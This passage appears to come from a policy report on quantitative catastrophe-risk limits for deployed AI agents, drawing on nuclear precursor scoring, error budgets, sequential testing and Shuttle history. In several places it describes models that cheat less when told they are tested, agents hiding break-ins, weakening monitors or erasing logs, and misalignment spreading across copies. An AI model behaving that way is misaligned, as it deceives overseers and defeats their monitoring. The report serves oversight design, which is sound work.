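| None | 3 million |
| 90% | 30 million |
| 99.9% | 3 billion |
| All | No number is enough |

The last row describes the perfect deceiver from the original objection. In peralice's experiment, the line about measurement cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about 79% but Fable 5.1's by only 7%. If those fractions held generally, testers would have to multiply Fable 5.2's test rates by about five and could leave Fable 5.1's almost unchanged. The true factors may be larger, because a model can suspect a test even when nobody mentions one. The difference between the two versions also shows that developers can't reuse one model's correction for the next.

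For common failures, developers can estimate *c* by comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. They found more failures in tests than in real work, so correcting for the difference would lower the rates for their models. Catastrophic failures have no real-world rate to compare with, and a model might conceal a plan for a catastrophe much more carefully than it would conceal a shortcut in a programming task.

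When a model's motives depend on context, an average failure rate can hide the dangerous cases. For example, a model might be honest with customers but deceptive whenever a task involves its own replacement. Developers should then measure the failure rate in each context separately and limit the model's access in the worst ones.

Evaluators also need to know whether copies become deceptive independently. If each of ten million copies has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of being deceptive, about 10,000 are deceptive at any time, and the others can watch for and report them. If one widely shared message can make every copy deceptive, no honest copies remain to do this. Running 1,000 copies in the same context would help distinguish the two cases. If about one copy deceives, a rate is a reasonable description, but if nearly all of them do, the important number is the probability that the context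 arises.

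## Tracking failures in operation and deciding when to stop

Developers cannot tell whether a fleet is staying within its budget for catastrophes by counting how many occur. If the fleet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one in ten years, the count will almost certainly be zero, and it would probably still be zero if the risk were ten times higher. Nuclear regulators have the same problem. According to the Federal Register (2026), no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 was serious enough to include in the NRC's annual report to Congress on abnormal occurrences. The NRC therefore also studies lesser events and scores them by how close they came to damaging a reactor core.

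### How the NRC scores near-accidents

The NRC calls these events *precursors*. It began scoring them after a 1978 review urged it to learn more from operating data, and after the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains two kinds of score, both of which use a risk model of the particular plant:

- **Something went wrong.** If a storm cuts off outside power, analysts take that as given and calculate the chance that the remaining equipment and operators would have failed to protect the core.
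- **Equipment was broken, but nothing called for it.** Analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

Suppose a reactor's yearly chance of core damage is normally 1 in 100,000, but 3 in 100,000 without one of its emergency generators. If that generator is broken for three months, the score is a quarter of the added yearly risk of 2 in 100,000, or 5 in a million. A score of 1 in a million is normally enough to count as a precursor, and 1 in 1,000 makes it a "significant" one. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio scored 6 in 1,000 because it had a corroded reactor lid, cracked nozzles and possible faults in its emergency cooling at the same time. A reactor at the core damage benchmark would take 60 years to accumulate that much risk.

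Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. A generator that fails its monthly test may have been broken since the previous test, so they check whether another generator was out for maintenance during that month.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports from plant operators, which yielded nine precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that no operator had reported. Over ten years there were 74 precursors, and two of them made up about 65% of the total risk. Because a count doesn't show how much risk each precursor carried, the NRC also adds up their risk scores.

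### Graded responses

The NRC uses similar scores to decide how closely to supervise a plant. It assigns a colour to each fault that it blames on an operator's performance. Its oversight manual, reissued in May 2026, sets out five levels of response.

| Level | What puts a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green findings (below 1 in a million), or white ones that the operator found itself | Routine inspections |
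| 2 | White findings (from 1 in a million) | An extra inspection |
| 3 | One yellow finding (from 1 in 100,000) | A broader inspection and usually a public meeting |
| 4 | Several yellow findings or one red (from 1 in 10,000) | An outside review of safety culture, written commitments and possibly a shutdown |
| 5 | The NRC doubts that the operator can or will run the plant safely | A shutdown order |

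The exception at level 1 gives operators a reason to look for their own faults. AI developers would need a similar incentive, because they run most of the monitoring and could lower their incident counts by looking less carefully. The NRC also uses judgement to decide on a shutdown, so no score leads to one automatically.

### Error budgets at internet companies

Large internet services use a simpler rule that does stop work automatically. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes one from Google. A service that promises 99.9% success has an *error budget* of 0.1%, so if it receives a million requests in four weeks, up to 1,000 can fail. If the service exceeds its budget, the team halts all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and commit to fixing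 the cause.

Freezing releases works because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages. Engineers who want new features and engineers who want stability can also use the budget to settle arguments, since they agreed on the number beforehand. But Google Cloud (2018) conceded that a strict rule could freeze a team's releases for a month after one bad day, which "may not be acceptable". It recommended at least slowing releases sharply. Another Google Cloud post describes gradual steps, from an automated alert to asking developers for help and finally blocking releases.

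Two features of this system would not suit AI catastrophes. The budget refills every four weeks, which amounts to accepting a constant hazard rate. A freeze also leaves the current version running, which does not help if that version is dangerous, so an AI developer would have to withdraw the model or cut its access.

### Which AI events could count as precursors

Plausible precursors include hidden cheating, unauthorised access to a computer system, and false reports about what an agent has done. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores incidents by overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and by deception. It lists 25 incidents that involved some degree of both. In five of these, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring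 could have caught them all.

Some precursors appear only in real use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used reasoning models to look for signs in users' responses that a model had done something wrong. This can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, but probably not those that users don't notice.

Incidents in staged tests need a separate tally because, as Anthropic points out, they may not carry over to real use.

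### A chain from break-ins to catastrophe

Suppose a developer's monitor finds 16 cases in six months in which an agent broke into a system and hid the break-in. To estimate how many cases the monitor misses, staff stage 200 hidden break-ins, and the monitor catches 160, or 80%. The true number of cases is therefore about 20. A hidden break-in would have to be followed by three more steps to cause a catastrophe.

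| Link | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden break-ins | 20 | Monitoring, corrected for missed cases |
| The system could be used to cause a catastrophe | 1 in 100 | A survey of the systems agents can reach |
| The agent tries to cause one | 1 in 100 | A guess |
| The remaining safeguards fail | 1 in 50 | Staged attacks |

Multiplying these gives

20 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 4 × 10⁻⁵

or 1 in 25,000. The earlier division of a ten-year budget allowed each model 1 in 100,000, so this model is at four times its limit.

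The third link is almost entirely a guess because no agent has ever been in that position, whereas nuclear analysts have failure records for most of their links. If the right figure for the third link is 1 in 10,000, the model is 25 times below its limit, and if it is 1 in 10, the model is 40 times above it. The AI links also depend on one another, since an agent that deliberately broke into a power company's controls is much more likely to attempt harm than one that got in by accident while looking for a file. And a catastrophe might begin without a break-in.

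The chain is more dependable for comparisons. If a new version breaks in twice as often and nothing else changes, its risk from break-ins doubles, whatever the value of the third link.

### A stopping rule set in advance

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model after failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and better monitoring. The account gives no numeric threshold for either decision. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change the company's assessment.

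A developer could go further and agree on a rule with a regulator before release. In the example, each detected break-in represents 1.25 real ones and uses 25% of the model's limit. The rule might be:

- **20% of the limit in one event:** investigate within a week.
- **50% in total:** remove the kind of access involved from every copy.
- **100% in total:** withdraw the model and return to its predecessor, if that is safer.
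- **Any agent disables a monitor or erases logs:** pause at once, whatever the score.

The developer would have cut access after the second detected break-in and withdrawn the model after the fourth. Customers such as hospitals would need a fallback ready, or the withdrawal could itself do serious harm.

Four break-ins could also be bad luck. *Sequential testing*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, lets a tester check the evidence after every event while still controlling the error rates. The tester has to balance the risk of stopping an acceptable system against the risk of clearing an unacceptable one.

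Suppose one case of hidden cheating per million tasks is acceptable and four are not. The regulator allows a 5% chance of the first error and a 1% chance of the second, because leaving a bad model in use is worse. After *k* cases in *t* million tasks, the score is

k × ln 4 − 3 × t

Each case adds about 1.39 to the score, and each million tasks subtracts 3. The developer stops the model if the score reaches ln(0.99/0.05), about 2.99, and clears it if the score falls to ln(0.01/0.95), about −4.55.

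| Cases so far | Stop if they occurred within | Clear if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.5 million tasks |
| 1 | – | 2.0 million |
| 2 | – | 2.4 million |
| 3 | 390,000 tasks | 2.9 million |
| 4 | 850,000 | 3.4 million |
| 5 | 1.3 million | 3.8 million |

Cutting the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 1% would let an unacceptable model run about 50% longer, on average, before the rule stopped it.

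Clearing a model once is not enough if its behaviour can change. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that AIs could pick up bad goals during use and spread them to other copies, even if training left them aligned. If the score could keep falling, a long good record would delay detection of such a change. After ten million tasks with ten cases, 14 more cases in quick succession would be needed to stop the model. A common remedy is never to let the score fall below zero, so that three cases close together always stop the model, but even a good model will eventually trigger this rule by chance.

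### When a new model restarts the record

These rules work for fairly common events, but developers replace a model before its record is long enough to apply them to rare ones. In the earlier example with restricted access, each model takes about 456,000 dangerous actions in six months. Showing that it meets its target requires 138 million such actions without an error, which would take about 300 models, or 150 years. A perfect six-month record supports only a claim of fewer than one error in about 150,000 dangerous actions, while the target is one in 46 million. If a new model arrives every six weeks, a perfect record supports only a claim of fewer than one in 35,000.

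Even a short operating record influences judgements of risk. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Developers sometimes apply evidence about one model to later models. Anthropic (2025) set conditions under which its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 would also cover later models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. A developer could make such a decision numeric by counting each of the old model's clean trials as a fraction of a clean trial of the new model. At 10%, the 456,000 clean actions would count as 45,600. The fraction could be fairly high for a small update with the same abilities and access, but should be close to zero for rare flaws after a new training run.

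More capable models are the hardest case. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* compares gradual progress to testing a small bomb, then a slightly larger one, to find out whether a big one would ignite the atmosphere. Each safe test is little evidence that the next size up is safe unless somebody understands the physics.

Evidence of failures should carry over to a new model more easily than evidence of reliability. If one model hides its cheating, a regulator can reasonably assume that its successor does too until tests show otherwise. Records of how well safeguards such as spending caps have worked can also still apply to a new model, provided it is no better at getting around them.

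Developers can also test models on situations from past conversations instead of relying on the record of past failures. OpenAI took about 100,000 public conversations, had five of its models rewrite the final answer in each, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with those in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that such simulations can help forecast real rates, even when they start from public chats. But 100,000 conversations cannot reveal much about failures rarer than about one in 100,000, and older conversations may not trigger the failures that current ones do. It is also harder to simulate an agent's tools realistically than to simulate a conversation.

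### Which counts exist

New laws require developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition includes one real precursor, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act gives signatories two to 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm. Reports under both could be used to count incidents, but neither requires developers to report how many actions their models took over the same period.

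Voluntary disclosures sometimes include a denominator for calculating a failure rate, but it can be the wrong one. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity incidents involving its models and found four, one of which an earlier search had missed. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts. But the search was deliberately broad, and only 9.2 million transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer review. Among those, the rate was about one in 2.3 million.

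Rates also depend on who is using the system. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of 4,990 coding sessions in one collection. In another collection of 3,671 sessions, the rate rounded to 0.0%, meaning at most one case. A combined rate would be inaccurate for both collections.

The most useful missing figure is the number of consequential actions, broken down by what the agent had access to. Regulators would also need to know what share of staged misbehaviour the monitors catch and how much work agents do while a safeguard is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a rare example of that last figure. The American government's reporting programme for offshore oil and gas provides a denominator for its failure counts by publishing estimates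 of how many components of each type are in use alongside its reports on equipment failures.

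## Whether the numbers mean anything under deep uncertainty

In the break-in example, one step in the calculation was a guess, and changing it moved the model from 25 times below its limit to 40 times above it. Under deep uncertainty, most of the steps are guesses. Some critics conclude that regulators should not use such figures for AI, while others think a rough number is still better than none. Both sides can cite rockets and reactors, where the small risks engineers calculated can be compared with how often disasters happened.

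### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated risk of one in a billion is the chance of catastrophe if the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, added the case where it is wrong:

risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose the calculated risk is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The total is

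10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, which is 1,000 times the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so refining the calculation from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would lower the total by only 0.1%. A calculated risk of 1 in 1,000 would barely change.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if every biomedical journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would end in retraction. Many flawed papers never do. They sort flaws into three kinds:

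- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity.
- **Model.** The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones.

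Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, but their example of a proven flaw comes from an earlier collider at Brookhaven. Physicists had put the chance that the Brookhaven collider would convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion a year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. The corrected limit was even lower, below one in a trillion a year, so a flawed argument doesn't mean that the danger is real. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts, and argues that the upper limit on the risk from CERN's collider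 is mostly the chance that its safety assessment is wrong.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated, but a figure that is almost zero can't fall much further. Another worry is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world. They add that even if their own paper has a 90% chance of being wrong, the risk in the example is still about one in 10 million, 100 times the calculated figure.

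The weakest input is the risk if the argument is flawed, which they admit is very hard to estimate. If that risk is one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total falls to about 2 in a billion. If it is 1 in 10, the total rises to 1 in 10,000. The formula is therefore good for showing that a report hasn't established a risk of one in a billion, but poor for estimating the actual risk.

For AI, the chance of a flaw is probably much higher, because researchers have no well-tested theory of how advanced systems behave. Suppose a safety argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. Then the yearly risk if the argument is flawed must be below 1 in 1,000, however carefully the developer did everything else. With a second, independent argument that has the same chance of a flaw, the yearly risk if both are flawed would only have to be below 1 in 100. Physicists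 similarly used two arguments for the safety of CERN's collider. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate, and that if they didn't, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one. It eventually lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

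The managers did not base their figure on the failure record. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that destroyed Challenger, but NASA officials set this record aside because those rockets had carried no crew. They also misread a warning from an earlier flight, on which hot gas had eroded a rubber seal to a depth of one third of its radius. Because a test seal had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had never intended the seals to erode, so any erosion was a failure.

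Challenger is therefore better evidence against numbers that managers wanted to hear than against numbers in general, because the engineers' rough estimate was close. But a detailed analysis at the time would also have underestimated the risk just before Challenger's last flight, by a factor of about five. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) estimated this in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* by comparing NASA's later risk model with a version that left out what the agency learned from losing two shuttles.

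The same hindsight model estimated the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. That may be too high, because at 1 in 12 per flight, NASA had only about a 12% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, as it did.

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the shuttle's risk hardly improved during the first 25 flights. Twenty-four successful flights had not made it safer, because nobody had removed the causes of failure. The risk fell in steps, mostly after accidents had shown engineers what to fix. The total risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam, because more debris then hit the shuttle.

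### The 1975 reactor estimate and its review

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The accompanying press release put a neighbour's yearly chance of being killed by a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven outside experts to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were too narrow. The study made reactors look safer than they were by handling common-cause failures badly, and more dangerous by not counting operators' ability to improvise during an accident. In a January 1979 policy statement, the NRC said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk estimate as reliable.

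The industry disagreed about the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. But it agreed that the margins of error were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

### Counting core accidents

By about 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years. Researchers have used this record to check the predictions, but they count accidents differently. Benjamin and colleagues counted Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, added partial melts in France and East Germany, and counted the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately because the reactor-years included each one's operation. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability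 of nuclear accidents?*, used a longer list but counted Fukushima once. Rose and Sweeting used lists compiled by a newspaper and an energy researcher.

| Count | Core accidents | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Rose and Sweeting | – | 1 in 3,704 | 5 |
| Raju, Fukushima counted once | 6 | 1 in 2,541 | 8 |
| Raju, Fukushima counted as three | 8 | 1 in 1,906 | 10 |
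| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 | 1 in 1,450 | 14 |

Every count is well above the prediction. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the study covered American reactors and most of these accidents happened elsewhere. Benjamin and colleagues say that only Fukushima came from a kind of risk that analysts had included. Three Mile Island melted mainly because of poor control room instruments, and Chernobyl because of operator actions that no risk analysis covered. Counting Fukushima alone gives 1 in 15,000, which is close to the prediction. On this reading, the study was roughly right about the hazards it included but left out those that caused most of the accidents.

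Fukushima also shows how a calculation can go wrong even for a hazard on the list. The tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju calculated that if each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would be about one in 100 billion.

Researchers also disagree about whether reactors have become safer. Most of the accidents happened in the early decades. When Escobar Rangel and Lévêque allowed for steady improvement, their estimate for 2011 fell to about 1 in 31,000, fairly close to an industry prediction of 1 in 50,000. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning from past accidents. Raju found that even rapid improvement could not reconcile the record with manufacturers' figures for newer designs, which run from 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 10 million. This mismatch is good evidence against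 the method that produced those figures, though the new designs themselves had little or no operating record.

The choice of model also determines how much one more accident changes the estimated risk. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque calculated that Fukushima raised the estimated accident rate by 8% in a model that assumes a constant rate, and more than tripled it in a model that assumes a steadily falling rate. In their preferred model, which gives recent years more weight, the estimated risk for the following year rose tenfold.

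A falling accident rate can also mislead when one accident causes most of the harm. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) found that accidents costing at least $20 million had become rarer per reactor since the 1970s. But Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in their data.

Even after 15,000 reactor-years of operation, researchers using the same ten accidents can estimate the accident rate at either 1 in 1,450 or 1 in 31,000 per reactor-year, and AI has no comparable record.

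### The case against the numbers

Engineers usually respond to such failures by improving the calculation. John Downer, who studies how experts judge technology, doubts that this can ever be enough. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that even the most rigorous assessment may contain errors nobody can detect, because tests and models have built-in limits. In *Empires built on sand* (2021), Downer and Ramana studied the NRC's disputed approval of the AP1000, a reactor whose maker put its core damage frequency at about 1 in 2 million a year. They concluded that such assessments rest on different foundations from most engineering.

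Airliners are a difficult case for this view, since they have come close to the reliability that regulators ask for. This is probably partly because manufacturers change designs slowly and learn from every crash. Neither would help with an AI catastrophe that could happen only once.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument about human extinction from AI in 2024. A forecaster can work from past cases, as car insurers do, or from a tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published percentages as feelings expressed in numbers, and as too unreliable to guide policy. A good record of forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at judging very rare events. This is a strong objection to a numeric target for extinction, but a much weaker one to a limit on database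 deletions, which happen often enough to count.

In 2025 the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought together experts from AI, nuclear power and aviation. According to the OECD's account, participants warned against copying the older industries' thresholds because AI systems are new and keep changing, there is little data on past incidents, and a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many settings to assess. Some replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is fair, but a reactor has only one purpose, and even in 1975 analysts had failure rates for many of its parts. Participants also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it.

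*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, which collects standards from seven fields, raises a concern about incentives. It opposes having regulators ask AI companies for "fake low probabilities" supported by clever experiments, and prefers a general rule of abundant caution. A company that needs a low number to release its product will probably find someone to produce one. NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 shows that this concern is realistic.

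### What a rough number can do

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the Challenger launch, replies that risk managers often have no alternative to using imprecise, disputed probabilities based on experts' judgement, because doing nothing also carries risks. The engineers who opposed the launch had no large statistical trials either.

Somebody who refuses to name a probability may still act on one. Suppose a regulator rejects a $10 million safeguard as too expensive, although it would halve the chance of a $100 billion accident. The safeguard would be worth its cost if the chance without it were above 1 in 5,000, so the regulator has implicitly judged the chance to be lower. Stating the figure would let others challenge it.

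Stating risks as numbers also reveals disagreements. NASA's managers and engineers could all have called the shuttle's risk "low" even though their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000. Showing the calculation also helps readers find the assumption to question. In 1966, General Electric put the yearly chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million by multiplying the failure rates of three safety systems, each expected to fail once in 100 years. Readers who see this can ask whether one event could disable all three.

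A study can rank hazards well even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong. Lewis and colleagues noted that the 1975 study had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of reactor accidents, and complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Six months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

The estimates are also more useful for rejecting a plan than for approving one. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. If the known hazards add up to 1 in 2,000, the plan fails, because any hazards the analysts missed can only add to the total. If the known hazards add up to 1 in a million, the plan may still exceed the limit because of missed hazards. The rejection is sound only if the analysts did not greatly overestimate the known hazards, and the dispute over the 1975 study shows that it can be hard to tell whether they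 did.

One objection to acting on rough numbers is that anyone could then block any activity by claiming it has a small chance of causing a terrible enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from small. Narayanan and Kapoor reject those probabilities, so this answer will not persuade them.

### Combining scenarios with estimates

AI risk researchers are trying to make the guesses more disciplined. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as writing out each step from a hazard to the harm, then estimating how likely each step is and how severe the outcome would be. They criticise most published estimates for measuring only what a model can do, which is one input to the risk. They also want analysts to test how well calibrated their experts are and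 to account for links between the steps.

The links matter a lot. Suppose experts give these ranges for one route to a catastrophe:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that the AI makes an attempt workable | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that other defences fail | 0.1% | 10% |

Multiplying the low figures gives one catastrophe in 100,000 years, and multiplying the high ones gives one in 10 years. A common method instead simulates thousands of cases, picking a value for each step at random. If the experts' errors are independent, high and low values partly cancel out, and the range narrows to between about one in 17,000 years and one in 60. If the experts tend to err in the same direction on every step, the true range is closer to the wider one.

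Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators require developers to build such models, have independent experts audit them, and compare the results with limits set beforehand. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that some safety practices emerging at AI companies conflict with established risk management, so developers would have to change more than how they calculate risk.

### Using ranges

A regulator can base decisions on the range instead of a single estimate. The simulated range above extends from just within a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years to far outside it, which is enough to justify withholding approval until the developer adds safeguards or finds better evidence. If the whole range exceeded the limit, the regulator could refuse approval outright.

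Ranges are also enough for deciding what to study next. The simulated range is about 280-fold. Narrowing the third step from a hundredfold range to a tenfold one would reduce it to about 54-fold, while learning the exact number of attempts would reduce it only to about 170-fold. But a range is only as reliable as the experts' judgment of how much they don't know, and even the industry thought the margins of error in the 1975 study were too narrow.

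### Reducing risk as far as is practicable

Regulators can often apply Britain's duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable without estimating the total risk. For example, if a one-day delay on orders to DNA synthesis companies imposes little burden and clearly blocks a route to harm, a regulator can require it without knowing how likely an engineered epidemic is.

This is enough for deciding whether to add a safeguard to an activity society has already accepted, but it doesn't help decide whether to accept the activity. A developer could take every practicable precaution and still leave a 5% chance of extinction, which is why the British scheme also has an upper limit.

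### Margins and layers of defence

Engineers can also leave room for hazards they have missed. Benjamin and colleagues used the history of rockets and reactors to suggest how large the unknown risk of a system is compared with its calculated risk:

| Conditions | Unknown risk as a multiple of known risk | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same system, with a stable failure rate | 0 | Mature rockets and the late Shuttle |
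| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure | About 1 | Early Delta rockets |
| Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule as important as safety | About 2 | Early Atlas rockets |
| New technology, significant time pressure, with cost or schedule as important as safety | About 4 | Early Shuttle |
| Technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, schedule above safety | Up to 9 | Early Soviet Soyuz rockets |

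If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the calculated risk must be at most 1 in 50,000 with a multiple of 4, and at most 1 in 100,000 with a multiple of 9. Companies racing to build superhuman AI probably belong in the last row.

Even a tenfold margin is small compared with the thousandfold correction in Ord and colleagues' example. The margins are based largely on rockets that failed often enough for engineers to learn what they had missed. There is no such record of failures for a system with a calculated risk of one in a billion, so nobody knows how large its margin should be.

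Layers of defence don't require a probability estimate. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine calculated risks with fixed requirements, such as aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures. They want more research into AI that developers can prove is safe, because the opacity of current models makes it hard to give firm guarantees about the models themselves.

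In the meantime, regulators could set fixed requirements for the equipment around a model, such as requiring that no single agent, password or approval be enough to start a dangerous action. Safety margins and layers of protection may be enough for an agent with limited access, because engineers understand spending caps and disconnected networks much better than they understand the model. They are not enough for a system that might find a way around all the layers at once.

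### Waiting until somebody understands the system

The strictest alternative is to forbid an activity until its developers can explain why it will be safe. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how engineers get unfamiliar machines to work the first time. They predict the machine's behaviour from its parts, then check those predictions with tests that produce a lot of data rather than a simple pass or fail. Engineers on the Parker Solar Probe could not test their equipment in the sun's corona, but one component the essay describes worked well there.

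Feynman also thought that confidence required detailed understanding. Aircraft engine makers usually test materials first, then parts, then the whole engine. NASA had the shuttle's main engine designed and assembled all at once, which made faults expensive to trace and fix. Large AI models are a more extreme case, because training produces the whole model at once and developers have to work out afterwards what the parts do.

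Before each major increase in a model's abilities or access, a regulator could require the developer to publish predictions of how the model will behave under new conditions, and to go ahead only if independent tests confirm them. This rule would suit steps that nobody could reverse, such as letting an AI design its successors without supervision, but it would be excessive for a bookkeeping agent whose mistakes a bank can refund.

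Waiting also has drawbacks. Patients might miss out on treatments that AI would have discovered, and a ban in one country may only move the work to another. "Understood" is also so vague that a company could claim it too early or an opponent could deny it forever. To settle such disputes, a regulator would again have to choose numbers, this time for how accurate the predictions must be and how many must succeed. But those numbers would apply to test results that people can check, rather than to the probability of an event that has never happened.
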